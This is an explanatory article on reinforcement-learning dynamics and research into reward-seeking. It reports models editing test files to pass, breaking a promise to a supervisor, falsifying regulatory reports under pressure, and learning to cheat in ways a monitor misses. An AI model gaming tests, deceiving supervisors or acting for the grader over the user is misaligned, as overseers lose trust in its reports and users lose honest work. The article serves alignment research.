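Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a trait that appears in no answers, however much reward it would earn. A rare trait grows slowly at first. With η = 0.1, it takes about 75 updates to go from 10% of answers to 50%, and about 470 to reach 50% from one answer in a million. Real training may never strengthen a trait that rare, because a run that samples 1,000 answers per update would produce it, on average, only once every 1,000 updates.

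A trait can spread without causing higher reward if it correlates with something that does. Soubki and colleagues call such a trait a hitchhiker, and compare it to the floppy ears and spotted coats that appeared within a few generations in silver foxes that the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred only for tameness. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, they gave every answer a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward, and a trait that correlated with quality but had no effect on reward. Over 2,000 updates, the trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative.

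### A hint that is often right

Soubki and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6. They used a version of GRPO, which has no critic. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the update makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Each prompt included a suggested answer from "another person". Only correct answers earned reward, whether or not they matched the suggestion.

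The researchers varied how often the hint was right in training, from 10% to 90%, and also trained models without hints. They ran each condition three times, for 100 updates per run, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers to each question. They measured how far the model followed hints on 512 questions with wrong hints, by comparing how often it chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer and when the hint suggested a different wrong one.

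Models whose training hints were right at least 50% of the time followed almost every wrong hint after training. When the training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, changing the hint had almost no effect on the trained model. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess.

When the hint was right half the time, half of the training questions distinguished "give the correct answer" from "give the suggested answer", yet the model still learned to follow the hint. In the grid worlds, agents stopped heading for the corner when about 10% of levels distinguished it from the cheese. The difference is probably due to skill, since a maze agent could learn to reach the cheese every time. If the small language model could solve only 40% of the questions itself, following a hint that is right half the time would raise its average reward from 0.4 to 0.5,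 so training would favour the proxy. Repeating the experiment with a model that already solves nearly every question would test this explanation. That model should ignore even a hint that is right 90% of the time, or at least have little reason to start following it.

Estimates from the Price equation came within 0.033 of the measured change in hint-following in every condition. The equation is true by definition, so the match mainly shows that about 2,000 sampled answers per update are enough to estimate its terms. Soubki and colleagues call the equation an accounting mechanism, not a forecast, because computing ω for an update requires the model that the update produced.

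They also applied it to traits inside a network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into thousands of features, to track features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base while the model trained on school arithmetic problems. They chose five features that correlated positively with reward before training, five that correlated negatively, and five that did neither. They trained only the layers after the one they measured, which kept the transmission term at zero. The first group generally rose and the second fell, but both levelled off after three to five updates, even though the model kept improving at the problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward therefore indicated which way it would move, but not how far.

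Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common. Researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research verified it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. They aim to identify the pressures behind a misaligned trait so that developers can change those pressures instead of training against the trait.

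### The advantage of starting out common

Two ways of answering can earn exactly the same reward and still grow at different rates. Geodesic, a research group that studies what models are like before reinforcement learning, shows this in a toy model. Each possible action *i* has a number θ_i, and its probability π_i is proportional to e^θ_i. Training for higher average reward changes these numbers in proportion to

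π_i · (r_i − r̄)

where r_i is the reward for the action and r̄ is the current average. The factor π_i is there because a model learns more about the actions it takes more often.

If actions A and B both earn the top reward, the logarithm of the ratio π_A/π_B changes in proportion to (π_A − π_B)(r_A − r̄). This is positive whenever A is more common and the model still sometimes fails, so A's lead keeps growing. Suppose A and B each earn 1, failure earns 0, and A starts out twice as common as B. Solving the equation gives:

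| Action | At the start | When failures have fallen to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 92.5% |
| B | 10% | 6.5% |
| Failure | 70% | 1% |

Under the simpler rule used for the Price equation above, A and B would have kept their ratio and ended at 66% and 33%. This is why the equation has to use ω. Even when two behaviours earn the same reward, the learning rule can favour the one that was initially more common.

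A and B can also stand for motives. Geodesic considers a model that sometimes does the task to help the user and sometimes to obtain a high reward. Both motives produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Whichever motive is more common at the start comes to dominate, and the training curves look identical either way.

When the rewards differ, a large enough head start for the lower-reward behavior only delays the switch to the higher-reward one. In another version of the model, honest attempts solve 80% of the tasks and cheating always works. If cheating is rare at first, the agent learns honest solutions, but with enough further training it switches to cheating. Stopping early would keep the honest behavior, much as it would have preserved a preference for the corner in the open cheese world.

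Chance also affects what a model learns. In simulations where the agent learned from small samples of actions, runs that started with A and B equally likely often ended with very different mixtures, depending on which action the first few updates happened to sample. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) gives an informal example with a real language model. Qwen3.5-2B was trained on rewards from 0 to 9 that it gave its own answers, in 60 runs, 30 for each of two ways of asking for the rating. All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. Before this training, the model always identified itself correctly. Afterward, some of the trained models took on other identities, and many claimed to have feelings. Runs with an ordinary grader should vary less, because self-reward has no fixed standard for the runs to converge on.

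Geodesic says its models don't prove that language models behave this way. Its models give each behaviour its own θ, whereas the behaviours of a real network share weights. As an empirical example, Geodesic cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models to mix several patterns of reasoning and then found similar dynamics in reinforcement learning, though these models were artificial too.

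### Why more environments could favour the grader

Geodesic's models have a single task, whereas developers train large models on many. The post *Physics of RL*, from March 2026, uses a toy model to ask when such training produces a reward-seeker, which it loosely defines as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward and acts on that reasoning. Every answer either contains such reasoning or relies on a local skill, a way of doing well that belongs to one environment. Three quantities determine which approach takes over:

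- The *skill gap* is how much more reward the model earns with reward-seeking reasoning than without it.
- *Learnability* is how fast each skill improves with practice. A skill gets more practice the more often the model uses it.
- *Transfer* is how much practice in one environment improves a skill, or increases a habit of reasoning, in the others.

With one environment, reward-seeking can win out over the local skill in two ways. It may earn more from the start, as long as the local skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or it may start out earning the same and improve faster. In this model, the local skill can also eventually become perfect, so full reward is possible without thinking about the grader.

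Adding environments can favor reward-seeking over local skills if reward-seeking transfers better between environments. Suppose 1% of a million training answers contain reward-seeking reasoning, and that reward-seeking transfers completely while local skills don't transfer at all. With 10 environments, each local skill gets 99,000 practice answers and reward-seeking gets 10,000. With 1,000 environments, each local skill gets only 990, but reward-seeking still gets 10,000. Under these assumptions, reward-seeking gets more practice than any local skill once the number of environments exceeds about one divided by reward-seeking's initial share of the answers, which is about 100 here.

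The post's simulations show the same kind of relation. The number of environments at which reward-seeking takes over forms a roughly straight line when plotted against reward-seeking's prior share on logarithmic axes. The result holds when environments differ in their similarity, their difficulty and the model's starting tendencies, as long as reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills.

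The post's conclusion depends mostly on these conditions, and it has no experiments with language models to test them. It also assumes that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help a reward-seeker do the same task, which it calls probably unrealistic. Relaxing this assumption would make it easier for reward-seeking to win out. A commenter argued that if skills are hard to learn and reward-seeking depends on the local skill anyway, training should just improve the local skill, which could have the opposite effect.

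Another comment on the post identifies a bigger problem. Arithmetic also transfers across many environments without being reward-seeking, and so does working out what the user wants and doing it. The model shows why varied training favours general strategies over narrow ones, but the intended goal may be as general as the proxy. Which of the two training favours would then depend on their prior shares and on how often the grader rewards something the user didn't want.

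### Diversity that counts against a proxy and diversity that doesn't

In the games, varied training favoured the intended goal only if the proxy lost reward in some levels, as it did when the coin was moved. This is compatible with the toy model's prediction that variety favours reward-seeking, because variety penalises only some proxies. Training on varied tasks discourages a habit of editing the file that contains a program's tests, because the habit fails on tasks with no such file. It does not discourage finding out what the grader rewards and doing that, because the grader determines the reward on every training task.

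A reward-seeking model can still be wrong about what the grader rewards. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes how a model may recognize a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, yet conclude that the test rewards following them. In training, this mistake would lower its reward, but the resulting update could correct the model's belief about the grader without changing its motive to seek reward.

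Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) conclude that the usual remedy for a proxy, adding training situations in which the proxy fails, may not work for reward-seeking in language models. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, is a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI and the most direct attempt so far to measure reward-seeking in a large model.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

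A reward-seeker and a faithful model may behave alike. When a commenter on *Physics of RL* described an AI that gives its user helpful exercise advice, the post's author replied that a reward-seeker could behave the same way. Even without a grader, it might do well by predicting what a good grader would reward. One might therefore doubt that the distinction between them matters.

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A model that earns high reward without representing its grader is not a reward-seeker, just as the CoinRun actor could reach the coin without detecting it. They argue that reward-seeking matters wherever oversight is missing or flawed. A reward-seeking model has nothing to guide its behaviour when no grader is present, and when the grader makes mistakes,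 it pursues what looks correct over what is correct. It may also score well on alignment tests because it recognizes what the tests reward.

This definition suggests testing a model by changing what it believes the grader rewards and observing whether its behaviour follows, much as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin and observed where the agent went. Højmark and colleagues do this by fine-tuning the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, training manuals and academic papers, that treat some claim about the grader as established fact. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show a model acting on it, so the model can't learn the behaviour by imitation.

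Stating the preference in the prompt works less well because models recognize it as a test. In one transcript, a model gave the faithful answer, but its stated reason was that graders would reward siding with the user.

Changing only the model's belief about the grader leaves another ambiguity. A model that learns that graders prefer one style of code might infer that users prefer it too, and adopt it for the users' sake. In preliminary tests, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents about a fictional EU law on coding style and similarly concluded that the leadership must endorse the law.

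The researchers therefore gave the grader and another authority opposite preferences. Let R(G_f, D_¬f) be how often a model's code has feature *f* after it has learned that the grader G prefers *f* and the other authority D prefers the alternative. A second copy of the model learns the reverse. The grader gap is

R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

A faithful model should follow D in both cases, giving a negative gap, and a reward-seeker should follow G, giving a positive gap. A model that ignores both authorities should have a gap near zero. The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, the fictional EU law. The features were style choices in Python code: two ways of building lists, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors.

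To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, the user or the leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the authority it had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader when the grader and the user conflicted. They attribute this to weak training of that version, because the original model already favoured the grader. They may be right, but the method has still been less successful at confirming a preference for users, which developers would most like to confirm.

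### Reward-seeking during the training of o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of a feature, a pair of authorities and a direction of preference, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

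Averaged over all tasks, the gap in favour of the grader rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever authority opposed it. The gaps between users, the leadership and the EU law changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were merely better at learning from documents, which should have widened those gaps too. The rise in the grader's gap was clear on the short Python tasks and one other set, but mixed on two sets, one of which contained more realistic programming exercises.

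Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but needed it to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise. The last column gives the gap in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which Højmark and colleagues use for their averages because percentages near 0% and 100% have little room to change.

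| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the first set didn't teach it to lie. The second set changed its behavior more. When the checkpoint believed that the grader rewards honesty, it nearly always kept its promise, even though it also believed that the leadership preferred a finished task. A second test, in which the model faced penalties unless it falsified regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

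The models' written reasoning would have been a poorer guide, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same approach to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have given it less incentive or opportunity to reason about graders. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training recipe extensively to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model may only mean that the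 recipe doesn't suit it. Training a version of Olmo to maximize its grader's score, and checking that the method detects the change, would help separate these explanations.

The measure also doesn't show why a model follows the grader's preferences. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a model might want high reward in the current episode, reinforcement of each individual action, or to be deployed. All three motives could produce the same results in these tests but different behaviour after training.

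### When cheating in training carries over

Real graders make mistakes that reward the proxy directly. A model that learns to exploit such a mistake is gaming its specification, under the distinction drawn earlier. Goal misgeneralization also occurs if the model learns something broader, such as a readiness to satisfy the grader even where cheating was never possible.

Højmark and colleagues found signs of this in two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks. The training rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both models learned to edit the test files. The researchers then gave them the documents about coding style, which never mention cheating. On the choice between two ways of building lists, the average gap in favour of the grader was:

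| Model | Before training to cheat | After training to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The reward never depended on how the models built their lists, so they must have learned something more general than how to edit test files. The smaller change in Kimi K2.5 fits Redwood's impression that it had learned less from the training. The Kimi result is also harder to interpret because the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, and Kimi is another company's model.

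At Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that models that learned to reward hack in realistic training environments also misbehaved in other ways. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites that study as evidence that reward hacking could carry over to sabotage of research. It also lists deception, help with prohibited activities and autonomous cyberattacks as other possible effects.

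Anthropic has also looked for grader awareness inside its models. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of it in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders became more common during training. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and reduced the reward it earned. Like the edits to the maze network's cheese channels, this intervention shows that the model uses the information, but not whether it would prioritize satisfying the grader over doing what a user wants.

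Penalizing detected cheating can teach a model to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. GRAFT, a method from Hu, Ward and their colleagues, lets the model learn from detected cheating but confines those updates to a separate set of parameters, which the developers remove after training. In small models with simple monitors, removing these parameters also prevented cheating that the monitors could not detect. If this works because the separate parameters collect a general tendency to cheat, it relies on the same generalization from one behaviour to others that makes reward hacking dangerous.

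### Rewarding good behaviour in a small share of training

If bad behaviour can spread from one kind of task to others, good behaviour might too. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, June 2026) tested this using synthetic conversations written around 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 domains including health, law and engineering. Each conversation requires judgment to answer well. In one, a user has 50 minutes before an important visit and wants to update the software of 620 warehouse robots so that their lights look brighter. The grading criteria favour a workaround or a small, reversible update.

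These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data, and the rest was an ordinary mixture. A comparison model was trained from the same starting point, with the same amount of computation, on the ordinary mixture alone. On new conversations about seven of the traits, the first model scored an average of 0.607 and the comparison model scored 0.406.

The first model also did better on 44 of 53 independently designed tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. The tests covered deception, reward hacking and scheming, and some involved tool use, which the added conversations did not train.

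Overlap between training and test topics doesn't seem to explain the gains. When the added 5% was only conversations about health, the model improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of cheating in code. Another model, whose added 5% left out health and science, still improved on tests of health and mental health.

Under the Price equation, rewarding one good trait should raise others that tend to appear in the same answers. Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for a similar correlation across models by comparing the scores of OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many alignment tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do slightly better on others, with an average rank correlation of 0.107. A single underlying factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% in shuffled data. The tests therefore have something in common, but most of the variation is specific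 to particular tests or groups of tests.

These results may mean that the model became more honest and careful, or that it learned that graders reward honesty and care. A reward-seeking model that recognized the 53 tests as tests would improve on them too. The lower rates of cheating in code count somewhat against the second explanation, because a model optimizing only to pass would have had a reason to cheat. But such a model might have avoided cheating because it predicted that the real grader would check for it.

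The trained model was also more resistant to prompts meant to make it behave badly, and it kept more of its good behaviour after the researchers fine-tuned it to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. They say that isolating the cause will take further work. It would be more informative about motives to fine-tune the trained model and the comparison model on documents in which the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and then on documents in which the two are reversed. If the 5% of added data had changed what the trained model was pursuing, its honesty should depend less than the comparison model's on what it believes the grader rewards.
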